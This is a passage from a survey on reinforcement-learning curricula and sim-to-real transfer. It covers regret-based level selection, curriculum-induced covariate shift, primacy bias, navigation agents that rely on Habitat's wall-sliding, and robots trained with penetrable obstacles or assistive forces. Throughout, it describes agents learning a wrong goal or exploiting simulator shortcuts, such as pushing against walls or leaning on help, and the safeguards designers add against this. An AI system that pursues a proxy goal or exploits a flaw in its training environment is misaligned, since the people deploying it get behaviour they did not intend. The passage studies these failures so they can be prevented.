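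Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove both halves of this argument. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the share of revealing levels is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates, a policy that fully pursues the wrong goal can pass as well trained. The alternative is to minimise the largest regret over all levels:

$$\min_\pi \max_\theta G(\pi;\theta).$$

If the agent can see the whole level and training gets within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum, the agent's average shortfall is at most $\varepsilon$ on any mix of the available levels. The guarantee applies to the objective, which practical algorithms only approximate.

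The experiments used three small grid games. Two involved a mouse looking for cheese, which was usually in a corner or on a dish in training levels, and the third was a version of Keys and Chests. The baseline drew levels at random from a fixed mixture. One regret-based method stored and replayed high-regret levels, and a more advanced one also made small edits to them. To estimate the best possible return on a level, the methods used either the highest return from any earlier attempt at it or the exact value from a program that solved it.

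With random sampling, agents learned the wrong goal in the corner game and in Keys and Chests unless at least about 10% of training levels were revealing. In the dish game, 1% was enough, and training for much longer helped only slightly. The regret-based methods all learned the right goal in the corner game at 1%, and some at lower shares. The editing method with exact answers was robust in all three games at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

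The same method failed in Keys and Chests when it used the practical estimate of regret, and did worse than random sampling. Agents rarely open every chest by luck when chests are scarce, so the best return they had achieved was well below the maximum. Regret on the revealing levels therefore looked small, and the method selected them too rarely.

The method also cannot replay a situation that never occurs. When no training level distinguished the intended goal from the misleading cue, the method worked only if its edits could create such a level, for instance by moving the cheese out of the corner. The designer must also have a reward function that is correct in these unusual levels. Regret-based selection reduces the need to guess which cue will mislead the agent, but someone still has to build an environment in which that cue can vary.

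### Curricula that change the odds

Replaying some levels more than others changes how often each situation occurs. This is harmless in the cheese mazes because the agent can see where the cheese is, but it can mislead an agent about something hidden. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this curriculum-induced covariate shift. Their example is a self-driving car that trains on realistic roads, but too many of them have invisible ice, so it drives too slowly in fair weather.

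One test game has up to eight rooms with locked doors. In the last room, the agent eats an apple or a banana. Only one is correct, and the agent can't tell which. A correct apple earns 3 and a correct banana earns 10. In the target game, the apple is correct 70% of the time, so always choosing the banana earns $0.3 \times 10 = 3$ on average and always choosing the apple earns $0.7 \times 3 = 2.1$. If a curriculum made the apple correct 80% of the time, the apple would earn 2.4 on average and the banana 2, so the agent would learn to choose the apple, which is the wrong choice in the target game.

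In the experiment, a regret-based curriculum kept changing which fruit was the better choice, and its agents did worst. Agents trained with random sampling averaged a return of about 1 because they struggled to get through the rooms. A curriculum that chose the number of rooms but kept the fruit's natural odds did best.

A driving game shows why natural odds are not always enough. Tiles of the track could carry invisible ice that made steering by acceleration or braking impossible. Jiang and colleagues trained agents on short tracks where ice was usually rare and tested them on longer Formula 1 tracks:

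| Training method | Average return, ice at its usual odds | Average return, 40% of tiles icy |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 581 | 95 |
| Regret-based curriculum | 543 | 43 |
| Same curriculum, ice left at its usual odds | 618 | 75 |
| Regret-based curriculum with corrected updates | 616 | 195 |

The corrected method lets the curriculum choose unusually icy tracks, but at each step a second simulator redraws the hidden ice according to its true odds, given what has happened so far. The agent learns from the redrawn outcome, so it gets practice in unusual situations without learning that they are common. The method requires knowing the true odds and having a simulator that can be reset to any moment.

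The uncorrected curriculum gave agents less ice than random sampling did, because ice-free tracks offer higher returns and so failures on them produce more regret. The curriculum did worse than random sampling at the usual odds, but that difference is within the noise. The difference between it and the two corrected versions is clearer. The driving test measured returns, so it doesn't show how much of the shortfall came from a mistaken expectation about ice.

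### Early experience that outlasts its stage

Most of the CoinRun and maze tests were zero-shot, so they don't show whether practice with moved prizes would remove the wrong goal. One result from Armstrong and colleagues suggests that a little practice helps. Their company's proprietary method compared unrewarded images from the new levels with rewarded ones from training and proposed two goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end, from which a person chose the coin. The agent then practiced for 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the method's estimate of the reward. It collected the coin in 71.7% of levels, compared with 59.1% for the standard agent. The experiment didn't include an agent trained with randomly placed coins from the start, so it doesn't show how much the wrong goal still affected the agent's behavior.

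An agent's habit can also remove the experience it needs to unlearn that habit. In another grid game from Shah and colleagues at DeepMind, the agent earns a point for each tree it cuts, and the game never resets. Trees grow back more slowly as fewer remain. A new one appears in about 29% of steps when nine are left, about 9% when one is left, and one step in a million when none are left. While the agent was unskilled, cutting faster always earned it more, so it learned to cut as fast as it could and then felled every tree. After a long period of almost no reward, it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers set the minimum growth rate to zero, the trees never grew back and the agent never recovered. Here the researchers tracked the harmful behaviour directly by measuring how eagerly the agent cut trees when few remained.

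Most other work on the lasting effects of early training measures general performance. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, suspected that the changing data of early reinforcement learning leaves a permanent mark. They first tested the idea on CIFAR-10 photographs, altering the data for 1,000 epochs and then training on the full, correct set for 1,500 more:

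| First 1,000 epochs | Final training error | Final test error |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered data | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Some wrong labels, redrawn every epoch, with fewer over time | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Fixed wrong labels, gradually corrected | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| A small subset of pictures, gradually enlarged | 0.18% | 23.4% |

The subset did the most harm, even though all its pictures and labels were correct and it grew into the full set, as a curriculum normally does. But the learning rate was small and constant, and Pawlak's later results with blur suggest that a higher rate after the switch might have undone some of the harm.

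Igl and colleagues also varied how useful the early features were for the final task. Nearly useless features did little lasting harm. Relevant but mediocre features did much more, apparently because the network kept using them instead of learning better ones. This fits the finding that a blurred first stage did more damage than random noise. It also suggests that a coarse copy could leave a longer-lasting performance gap than an unrelated game, even if the copy teaches no wrong goal.

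One proposed way to improve generalisation in game agents is to train a fresh network at intervals to imitate the current one, then continue with the fresh network. On several Procgen games, with 500 training levels, this improved scores on new levels. In one of the games the training score didn't rise, so the gain there came from better generalisation. The method probably wouldn't stop a CoinRun agent from running past coins, because the fresh network copies the old one's actions in training levels, where seeking the coin and running to the end look the same.

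Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced a more extreme failure with a simulated four-legged robot. They collected 100 steps of experience, updated the robot's network 100,000 times on that data, then resumed normal training. The robot still hadn't recovered after almost a million further steps. In a second experiment, they made an agent learn poorly by updating it nine times per step. They then gave its stored experience to a new network with the same settings, which quickly learned to run well.

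The poorly performing agent had therefore collected adequate data but could not learn from it. To fix this, Nikishin and colleagues periodically reset some or all of the network's layers while keeping the stored experience. On a set of simulated control tasks, resets raised one algorithm's typical score from 501 to 656 and another's from 569 to 762. None of these tests measured whether an agent had learned the wrong goal.

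Resetting is also less straightforward between different environments. The stored experience in these experiments came from the target task. If the delivery robot kept its experience from the maze, a reset network could relearn that bumping into walls carries no penalty. And if the old policy never tried the halfway door, resetting the network would not add that door's reward to the stored data.

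### Negative transfer between tasks

Negative transfer means that earlier training makes a new task harder to learn. *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* (2025) notes that in continual learning, where a system learns one task after another, the term can also mean that learning a new task damages knowledge of an old one. Only the first meaning matters for a curriculum.

Recent results also suggest that whether training on one task helps or hinders learning another depends on the pair of tasks. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measured these effects between the tasks in several sequences. Most were negative in a sequence of simulated robot-arm tasks and positive in a sequence from the video game Space Invaders. Another sequence also had mostly positive effects, but its negative ones were particularly strong. The order of tasks mattered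 too, as some robot-arm tasks helped with many others but were themselves harder to learn after almost any other task. A designer therefore can't judge a practice stage by its similarity to the target task alone, since two tasks are equally similar whichever comes first.

More variety doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that training on diverse tasks helps agents transfer what they learn but makes it harder for them to keep learning. Starting afresh on a new task avoids negative transfer but discards anything useful the agent has learned. *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore uses the first interactions with a new task to test which starting point performs best. Such a test could reject a policy that has learned little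 of use in the maze, but it would be less likely to reject one that heads for the far end of the corridor, because that policy does well at most doors.

Moving the goal between stages doesn't always slow learning. In *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent learned to reach a green tile in a grid of rooms, and then the tile moved to another room. The agent had separate policies for choosing subgoals and for carrying them out, so its movement skills could remain useful after the tile moved. It learned the new location in about 21% fewer episodes than an agent starting from scratch, and reached a better return. The 21% figure excludes the episodes spent on the first location, and the experiment didn't count how often the agent went back to the old room.

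## Navigation agents trained in simulators with simplified motion

Researchers who train navigation robots in simulated buildings usually simplify how the robot moves, because a simulator that ignores legs, motors and friction runs much faster. In some simulators, a robot that hits a wall slides along it. In others, a legged robot moves instantly from one position to the next without taking steps. Researchers have moved agents trained in each of these ways to stricter simulators or real robots, where they can see which habits the agents keep.

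### Sliding along walls in Habitat

The Habitat simulator lets robots slide along walls by default. A forward command typically moves the robot 25 cm, so a robot that drives into a wall at 30° still advances roughly 22 cm ($25 \times \cos 30°$), while a real robot with a bump sensor stops. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line, so when a robot slid around an obstacle, the recorded path could pass through the obstacle and be shorter than the path the robot took.

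*Sim2Real Predictivity* examined whether success in the Habitat simulator predicts success on a real robot. The task was point-goal navigation, in which an agent uses a camera and a reading of its own position to drive to given coordinates in an unfamiliar place. The researchers arranged cardboard boxes in a laboratory room in three ways, scanned each arrangement with a 3D camera and loaded the scans into Habitat. Nine agents, none trained in that room, each drove five routes in every arrangement. They drove each route three times on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, and three times in the scanned copy, for 810 runs in total. Because the layouts matched, differences between the simulated and real results came mainly from the simulator's motion and sensing.

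The researchers summarised the match with a sim-to-real correlation coefficient. If agent $i$ succeeds in a share $s_i$ of simulated runs and a share $r_i$ of real ones, the coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the two:

$$\text{SRCC} = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(r_i-\bar r)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2\,\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2}}.$$

Under the settings of a 2019 navigation contest, the coefficient was 0.18. Nearly every agent succeeded in almost all its simulated runs, while success on the real robot varied widely. The researchers then searched for better settings by turning sliding on or off and varying the random motion noise. With sliding off and no noise, the coefficient rose to 0.844.

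They also used a score that accounts for route length. A failed run scores 0, and a successful one scores the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the agent's route. The correlation for this score rose from 0.603 to 0.875, and the simulator ranked 5 of the 36 pairs of agents in the wrong order, down from 9.

Agents can perform much worse in reality than in simulation even when their success rates in the two are highly correlated. If three agents succeed in 95%, 85% and 75% of simulated runs but 45%, 35% and 25% of real ones, the correlation coefficient is 1, although every agent's success rate is 50 percentage points lower in reality. The coefficient therefore measures whether a simulator is useful for choosing between agents.

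In *What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations* (2023), Silwal, Yadav and colleagues applied the coefficient to robot arms and found that it depended heavily on how closely the simulated task matched the real one. For policies that learned from demonstrations on real hardware, it was about 0.9 with matched simulations and −0.475 with a general set of simulated benchmarks. None of the policies trained in simulation could pick up a bottle on the real arm, although they had succeeded in 70–87% of simulated attempts. Navigation transferred much better, and one agent trained in Habitat reached its goal in nine of ten real runs.

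### Whether training with sliding made the real robots worse

The researchers kept the nine agents fixed and changed only the simulator in which they tested them, so the rise from 0.18 to 0.844 does not show a benefit of training without sliding. Six of the nine had already trained without sliding. The table gives their route-length scores on the real robot. The noise is random error in the simulated robot's movements during training.

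| Agent's input | Trained with sliding, no noise | Trained without sliding, half noise | Trained without sliding, full noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth camera | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Depth estimated from a colour image | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Colour camera | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

Of the three agents trained with sliding, one scored higher than both agents trained without it, and the other two scored between them. These scores don't show that training with sliding is a general disadvantage, although the researchers write that policies that exploit sliding fail badly on real robots. The comparison also can't separate the effect of sliding from that of motion noise, because only the two agents trained without sliding had motion noise.

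The laboratory may have been too easy to expose the habit, since it was a single room with large boxes. In simulated homes and offices full of furniture, turning sliding off lowered the scores of agents trained with sliding by an average of 0.27, and those of agents trained without it by 0.17. Much of the drop therefore reflects a harder test, in which any collision can leave the robot stuck. The extra 0.10 lost by the agents trained with sliding is a better estimate of the effect of that training, although the difference in noise also affects it.

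### Training with sliding, then without it

Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025), in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, came closest to testing whether the habit persists. Their agents received a picture taken at the destination and had to stop within a metre of that spot in at most 1,000 steps. This requires avoiding obstacles and working out where the goal is by comparing the current view with the picture.

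They compared two main agents. One had a small visual network that took both pictures stacked together and learned only from the navigation reward. The other had a larger visual encoder that had already learned to estimate the relative position of two cameras from their pictures, and that stayed fixed while the rest of the agent learned to navigate. Each agent trained for 500 million steps, and the further training in the last row added 100 million. The table gives success rates in buildings the agents had not seen.

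| Training | Sliding in the test? | Small network | Pre-trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| With sliding | Yes | 83.6% | 90.5% |
| Without sliding | No | 31.7% | 81.7% |
| With sliding | No | 54.6% | 59.5% |
| With sliding, then without | No | 65.7% | 79.6% |

The agent with the pre-trained encoder appeared to use sliding as an ordinary shortcut. It scored 22 points lower than one trained under the stricter no-sliding rule, but further practice recovered about 20 of those points. The remaining 2.1-point difference is small enough to be chance. In a separate check, changing the agent's memory size moved the no-sliding result by 2.0 points.

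Its routes were still less direct, though. The average efficiency of successful runs, calculated by dividing the route-length score by the success rate, was 59% after the two-stage training and 64% for the agent trained without sliding throughout. The old habit may partly explain the difference, but the comparison is rough because the two agents succeeded on different sets of routes.

The small network gave the opposite result, doing better in the strict test after training with sliding than after training under the strict rule. Monaci and colleagues think that an agent trained from scratch without sliding gets stuck so often that it seldom reaches the end of a route, and so gets little practice at recognising the goal. In most of its test runs, that agent stopped too early, far from the goal. An agent that slides past obstacles reaches the goal more often and learns more from each run. Similarly,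 the delivery robot discussed earlier never moves and so never gets a reward to learn from.

### Moving perception and action separately

To find out what the small network had learned from sliding, the researchers divided it into a perception part, which compares the pictures, and an action part, which holds the memory and chooses movements. They copied one part from the sliding-trained agent and trained the other from scratch without sliding. The copied part either stayed fixed or kept learning.

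| Copied from the sliding-trained agent | Copied part fixed | Copied part trained further |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 54.6% | 65.7% |
| Perception only | 26.4% | 38.5% |
| Action only | 0.0% | 6.1% |

After further training, an agent with only the copied perception part outperformed an agent trained without sliding from the start, which scored 31.7%. The copied action part was almost useless by itself, but it could still have learned useful skills. It depended on signals from its old perception part, and a new one would have had to learn to produce the same signals. Copying both parts led to a score 27 points higher than copying only perception, which suggests that the action part had learned useful skills too.

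Another test supports the idea that sliding improved perception. The researchers froze each visual network and trained a small additional network to estimate the goal's relative position from its output. The estimate was within 2 metres and 20° for 41.6% of picture pairs when the visual network had been trained with sliding, compared with 31.9% when it had been trained without. After further training without sliding, the figure was 41.4%, so the gain remained. The pre-trained encoder scored 96.8%. The second agent therefore already had this skill, which would explain why it gained nothing from sliding.

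The harmful habit transferred along with these skills. When the agents trained with sliding faced solid walls without further practice, they mostly failed by running out of time, usually far from the goal and stuck against an obstacle. Further practice raised the success rate, but the experiment didn't measure how often the agents still pushed against walls afterwards.

The two-stage agents trained for 600 million steps, while the comparison agents trained for 500 million. This difference can't explain the small network's jump from 31.7% to 54.6%, because both of those agents had the same amount of training. It could explain part of the rise to 65.7%, although the researchers chose 500 million steps because learning had levelled off by then. For the agent with the pre-trained encoder, the extra steps could hide lasting harm from the first stage. If another 100 million steps without sliding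 would have raised the comparison agent above 81.7%, the gap with equal training would be larger than 2.1 points.

All these tests took place in simulation, and none included a comparison with an easy stage that keeps the walls solid, such as one that starts the robot near the goal. Such a stage might have given the small network the same practice at recognising goals without teaching it to push against walls.

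### How much current agents rely on sliding

Two studies from October 2026 measured how much solid walls reduce the performance of agents that follow written directions, such as "leave the bedroom and stop by the piano". Pham, Luong and Le (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, ran six published agents on 1,839 routes in unfamiliar buildings, first with sliding and then with any forward step into an obstacle blocked. They also tested five of the agents with a guard, a simple program that can override a forward step. The guard records where the robot has been blocked, checks a depth image for nearby obstacles and turns the robot towards a clear path.

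| Agent | Success with sliding | Success with blocking | Success with blocking and the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETP-R1 | 64.6% | 50.5% | 57.4% |
| ETPNav | 56.9% | 41.5% | 52.2% |
| OmniNav | 67.5% | 31.4% | 60.7% |
| StreamVLN | 56.0% | 27.7% | 50.1% |
| CMA | 30.2% | 12.1% | 24.7% |
| Seq2Seq | 22.1% | 10.4% | Not tested |

OmniNav had the highest success rate with sliding but only the third highest when walls blocked movement. Depending on the agent, 39–57% of successful runs with sliding included at least one collision, and 44–91% of those runs failed with blocking. Of the successful runs without collisions, 11–42% failed with blocking.

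Most of the loss came from agents that kept repeating the same blocked move. CMA made about 300 forward steps into obstacles per run, out of a limit of 500. The guard recovered between 49% and 81% of the success each agent had lost, without retraining. In a separate test on ETP-R1, the memory of blocked positions accounted for all the improvement in success, while the depth check mainly made the successful runs cleaner.

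This behaviour fits a habit of sliding, but the agent may instead have never learned what to do when blocked. A blocked robot sees almost the same picture as before, so an agent that was rarely blocked in training may choose the same action again. Pham and colleagues did not compare otherwise identical agents trained with and without sliding, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

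In *Revealing and Bridging the Physical Executability Gap in Vision-Language Navigation*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) made the same change to three agents and found losses of 14 to 33 points. StreamVLN, the only agent in both studies, fell from 57.1% to 30.3%, close to the other team's result. They caution that a blocked step changes everything the agent sees afterwards, so the loss doesn't measure the effect of individual collisions.

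They then trained one of their agents, DualVLN, further with solid walls. Retraining the part that proposes short paths had little effect. Collisions fell from 34.0% to 29.7% of steps, and success stayed at about 51%. Adding a new part that scored the proposed paths and picked the safest useful one reduced collisions to 14.3%. With both changes, collisions fell to 12.7% and success rose from 51.5% to 53.6%. Most of the improvement therefore came from filtering the proposed paths, which may themselves have changed little.

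He and colleagues also tried the original and improved agents on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, with 20 instructions in each of three indoor settings. The share of runs that reached the goal without touching anything rose from 80% to 95% in a hallway, from 55% to 65% in a bedroom and from 30% to 45% on routes between rooms. Over all 60 instructions, successes rose from 33 to 41, an increase that could be due to chance.

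Research groups still differ on whether they let agents slide along walls. *GG-Nav* (2026) evaluates its agents in Habitat with sliding on, while *RTNav* (2026) turns it off. Pham and colleagues found only three papers with results on their type of task that state which setting they used. This makes published success rates hard to compare, and a designer who reuses a published agent may not know whether it was trained with sliding on.

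There is less evidence from real robots. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) identifies collisions as one of the main causes of failure on real robots, but differences in sensors, maps and motor control also affected its tests. *Autonomous Embodied Agents* (2025), a thesis, describes an agent trained with collisions that blocked its movement, to keep it from learning to slide. Running on a LoCoBot, the agent explored a real building without getting stuck. The thesis doesn't report a matching test with an agent trained with sliding, so it's unclear whether the precaution was necessary.

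### Removing leg physics while keeping walls solid

Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Sim2Real*, simplified motion in a different way. They trained agents to steer four-legged robots to given coordinates, using a depth camera. Every agent had the same job, which was to choose a forward, sideways and turning speed once per second. The training simulators differed in what happened next:

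- In the detailed version, a controller turned the chosen speeds into forces at the leg joints, and the simulator computed the resulting contacts and movements 240 times per second.
- In the simplified version, which roboticists call kinematic, the simulator calculated where the robot would be after one second at those speeds and put it there. If the robot would have hit something in its new position, it stayed where it was.

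The researchers then tested the agents on Spot, a commercial robot made by Boston Dynamics, in an office lobby full of furniture. Spot's own controller moved the legs. For each type of training, three separately trained agents drove the same five routes, for a total of 15 real runs per type. The table also shows the results in a scanned copy of the lobby. A near-collision means the robot came within 20 cm of an obstacle.

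| Training simulator | Success in the scanned lobby | Success in the real lobby | Commands per real run | Near-collisions per real run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat, detailed physics | 60% | 40% | 108 | 41 |
| iGibson, detailed physics | 20% | 68% | 77 | 13 |
| Habitat, simplified motion | 93% | 100% | 26 | 3 |

Two explanations for this result are plausible, and Truong and colleagues think both apply. The first is that agents trained in the simplified simulator had more experience. In a comparison run until learning levelled off, the simplified simulator produced 500 million training steps in three days, while the detailed one produced 50 million in seven. The agents trained with detailed physics did poorly even in the scanned lobby, which suggests that they had not learned to navigate well. No comparison with equal numbers of steps isolates this effect, but a designer with a fixed amount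 of computing time still benefits from the extra steps.

The second explanation is that detailed physics has errors of its own, which an agent can learn to depend on. Agents trained in one detailed simulator did much worse in another. For the A1, a smaller robot, success fell from 49.8% in Habitat's detailed physics to 22.3% in iGibson's. These agents also chose low speeds on the real Spot. The researchers suggest that fast walking was unstable in the simulator but not on the real robot. If so, the agents learned an unnecessary caution from the detailed simulator that they could not have learned from the simpler one.

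Both this simplification and Habitat's sliding leave out physics, but they go wrong in different situations. The simplified simulator assumes that the robot moves at the chosen speed, and Spot's controller roughly achieves this in reality. When the robot ends up a few centimetres from the predicted position, the agent sees this in its next image and can correct its course. Sliding rewards a move that is impossible in reality, and a robot that relies on it can stay stuck for the rest of the run. The simulation lemma doesn't capture this difference, because it assigns the maximum error to even a slightly wrong position. Cutler and colleagues allow a simulator to overvalue actions, as Habitat does with sliding, but this is safe only if the learner can test those actions in the target.

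The real-world test didn't fully expose the agents to solid walls, because the researchers left Spot's collision avoidance on for safety, set to act at 10 cm. The 15 runs also covered only five routes in one building. The method needs a robot that already has a reliable controller for its legs. Truong and colleagues limit their conclusion to tasks an agent can perform through high-level commands, such as choosing a speed or an object to pick up. They expect that learning to walk, or to handle objects with fingers, will still need detailed simulation.

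### When simplified motion is too simple

In *EIDA*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that training without simulating the legs can also fail badly. They trained steering agents for a Unitree Go2 in a simple two-dimensional simulator. An agent trained with the simulator's default motion model steered the real robot to its goal without a collision in only 4 of 20 runs. The robot swayed from side to side and hit obstacles. The researchers then recorded how the real robot responded to commands and fitted one model to its movements and another to the speed readings it reported. An agent that trained with these models and also received its five previous speed readings succeeded in all 20 runs.

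The improved simulator still had no leg physics, so this result supports the main idea of Truong and colleagues, but only if the simplified model predicts the movements that matter for the task. The Go2 could travel at 1 metre per second, twice Spot's limit in the earlier tests, which left less time to correct errors. The default agent's failures look like a performance gap, since the real robot didn't respond as the simulated one had, and nothing in the experiment shows that the agent had learned a trick.

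The better motion model was not enough by itself either. In tests of a wheeled robot in a separate physics simulator, the default agent succeeded in 71.7% of runs. Replacing only its motion model raised this to 73.3%, while the complete method reached 81.7%. An agent that had the fitted motion model but computed its speed readings directly from the predicted movement had the lowest success rate, 53.0%. An error in what a robot senses about its own movement can therefore do more harm than an error in the movement itself. The test on the real Go2 changed all the parts together, so it doesn't show which of them mattered there.

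*Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) provides a clearer counterexample. The researchers took agents that follow written directions and moved them from Habitat to a simulator with detailed physics, where the agents steered a humanoid robot that could fall over. Their success rate fell by about a third. The researchers then trained the same type of agent on routes recorded either with or without simulated walking. When the humanoid had to walk in the test, the agent trained on walking data succeeded on 18.8% of routes, compared with 13.5% for the other. It also fell in fewer runs, 18.6% compared with 25.7%.

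These agents learned differently from the ones tested on Spot, which may explain why the results seem to contradict each other. Truong and colleagues trained the Spot agents by trial and error, so a faster simulator gave those agents ten times as much experience. The agents here learned from recorded routes, where simulator speed gives no such advantage. A walking humanoid's camera also sways, and an agent can't learn to handle that from data recorded without walking. Camera height mattered too. On a four-legged robot with a camera only half a metre above the floor, an agent trained in Habitat succeeded on 4.7% of routes, while one trained on that robot's own data succeeded on 17.0%.

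The study also includes a two-stage curriculum, in which agents trained first in Habitat and then in the physics simulator with the humanoid. The table compares how these agents and agents trained only in the physics simulator performed on routes in unfamiliar buildings.

| Agent | Training | Success | Runs in which the robot got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | Physics simulator only | 15.9% | 3.7% |
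| Seq2Seq | Habitat first | 18.1% | 5.1% |
| CMA | Physics simulator only | 18.8% | 3.1% |
| CMA | Habitat first | 23.3% | 4.8% |

The Habitat stage raised success for both agents, as the sliding stage did for Monaci and colleagues' small network. The agents trained with the Habitat stage had also seen far more data, including about 175,000 more training samples, so the gain can't be attributed to the simplified motion. But they got stuck slightly more often, even in buildings they had trained in. Habitat usually allows sliding in this task, so the agents might have kept a habit of relying on it after training with real contact physics, or better agents might attempt narrower passages. Counting how often each robot keeps driving forward after it touches an obstacle, as Pham and colleagues did, would help distinguish these explanations.

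## Robot training that relaxes or randomizes physics

Habitat lets agents slide along walls by default, a setting researchers can easily overlook. Other roboticists deliberately suspend a physical rule and restore it before training ends. Their robots may at first walk through obstacles or be helped off the floor by an invisible upward force. This gives the robots an obvious shortcut, so designers usually add a safeguard against it. Domain randomization instead varies the simulator's settings from run to run, so that a trick suited to one setting fails in others.

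### Obstacles that a robot can pass through

In *Robot Parkour Learning*, Zhuang, Fu and colleagues (2023) taught small four-legged robots to climb boxes, leap gaps, crawl under bars and tilt themselves through narrow slits. A robot that can't yet climb gets stuck against the box and learns little. So in the first stage, the simulated robots could pass through obstacles, but they were penalized for how much of the body overlapped the obstacle and how deeply.

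If the penalty applied equally at every time step, a robot could reduce it by sprinting through. The researchers prevented this by multiplying the penalty by forward speed, $v_x$:

$$r_{\text{penetrate}} = -\sum_p \bigl(\alpha_5\,\mathbb{1}[p] + \alpha_6\,d(p)\bigr)\,v_x.$$

The sum runs over points $p$ on the robot's body. $\mathbb{1}[p]$ is 1 if the point is inside an obstacle and 0 otherwise, $d(p)$ is its depth, and $\alpha_5$ and $\alpha_6$ are fixed weights. Suppose the obstacle is a metre long and the penalty for overlap is 1 per step before it is multiplied by the robot's speed. At 50 steps per second, a robot moving at 1 metre per second spends 50 steps inside and one moving at 2 metres per second spends 25. Multiplying by speed gives both robots a total penalty of 50, whereas without it the faster robot's penalty would be half the slower one's.

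Each robot started at difficulty 0. The difficulty rose by 0.05 after an episode in which the robot's penetration of obstacles stayed below a threshold and fell by 0.05 otherwise, so a robot needed at least 20 good episodes to reach the maximum of 1. For climbing, the box was 20 cm at difficulty 0 and 45 cm at difficulty 1. When learning had nearly levelled off, the researchers made the obstacles solid, dropped the penalty for penetration and trained the robots further on obstacles of random size.

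The table compares this curriculum with training on solid obstacles throughout. The tests used a harder range of simulated obstacles than training did, and the policies received exact measurements of each obstacle.

| Skill | Solid obstacles throughout | Penetrable, then solid |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing | 0% | 95% |
| Leaping | 0% | 82% |
| Crawling | 93% | 100% |
| Tilting through a slit | 86% | 100% |

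Zhuang and colleagues then trained a single policy to imitate these specialists using a depth camera. In ten trials at each setting, a real robot running this policy climbed 40 cm boxes and leapt 60 cm gaps 80% of the time, and crawled under 20 cm bars 90% of the time.

The robot doesn't seem to have kept a habit of walking into obstacles. In the second stage, boxes are solid and stop the robot, so the habit no longer works. Many of the navigation agents in Pham and colleagues' tests kept repeating a blocked move, but when the real robot failed to climb a box, it pushed itself away and took another run-up. The robotics researchers only observed this, and didn't count how often the robot pushed uselessly against an obstacle.

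Robots can also learn parkour without the penetrable stage. *Extreme Parkour with Legged Robots* (2023), which appeared within weeks of Zhuang and colleagues' work, didn't use one. Its robot jumped obstacles twice its height and gaps twice its length, compared with about one and a half times for Zhuang and colleagues. The two systems differed in other ways, including their rewards, so this doesn't show that the penetrable stage limited the robots' performance.

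### Holding a robot up while it learns

A humanoid lying on its back has a similar problem, because random joint movements almost never get it up onto its knees. In *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2025) pulled a simulated Unitree G1, a 35 kg humanoid, upward with a force of 200 newtons, about 58% of its weight. The force fell by 20 newtons each time the robot's head was high enough at the end of an episode, so ten successes removed it.

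The robot could learn to rely on the pull to lift it, so the pull acted only when its trunk was nearly vertical, and the robot had to sit up by itself. With this curriculum, it stood up in 94% to nearly 100% of simulated tests, depending on whether it started on flat ground, a platform, a slope or against a wall. Without the pull, it learned to stand up only from the platform, which already supported its trunk. A reward for reaching unfamiliar states didn't teach it to stand up against the wall or on the slope either.

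The real robot stood up in all 20 trials without any pulling force. A version trained without a term that encourages smooth movement succeeded in only 11 of 20. The force curriculum made it possible to learn the skill, but reliable performance on hardware also depended on how smoothly the robot moved.

Huang and colleagues relaxed a second limit, on how large a movement the robot could command. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) had proposed a similar method, which they didn't test, of starting with high torque limits and lowering them. They noted that strong motors help a simulated character discover how to walk but also lead to unnatural movement. Huang and colleagues started with the full range of commands and reduced it in small steps to a quarter. On flat ground, this lowered a measure of jerkiness from 9.5 to 2.9. A limit fixed at a quarter from the start gave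 2.75, so the gradual reduction wasn't necessary for smoothness, although the researchers found the motions under the fixed limit less natural.

More recent projects often withdraw help according to the robot's progress. In *ZEST* (2026), a force steers the robot towards a recorded movement and shrinks to zero as the robot's own tracking reaches a target quality. *HuMBLE* (2026) uses a similar force and phases it out only once the robot tracks the movement consistently. *FootQuery* (2026) supports the pelvis and eventually withdraws the support on a fixed schedule, multiplying the maximum force by $(1-p)^{1.5}$, where $p$ is the share of the withdrawal period that has passed. A 70-newton limit falls to about 25 newtons at the halfway point. In *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), a robot arm holds up a real humanoid and slowly lowers until the arm bears almost none of the humanoid's weight.

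Several of these designs also discourage the robot from relying on help while it is still available. FootQuery penalizes the robot for using its support. In *Learning Motion Skills with Adaptive Assistive Curriculum Force in Humanoid Robots*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a second network to choose the helping force. They also randomly switch off parts of that force and, once the robot has achieved 80% of the target skill, add a reward for using less of it. They report 30% faster learning and more than 40% lower failure rates than baseline methods.

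*HULK* (2026) trains humanoids to work against external forces. During walking, these forces push horizontally against the commanded direction. A robot can learn to lean even on an opposing force, so a fifth of the simulated robots never experience it. This resembles the CoinRun experiments, where moving the coin in 2% of levels made agents miss it much less often.

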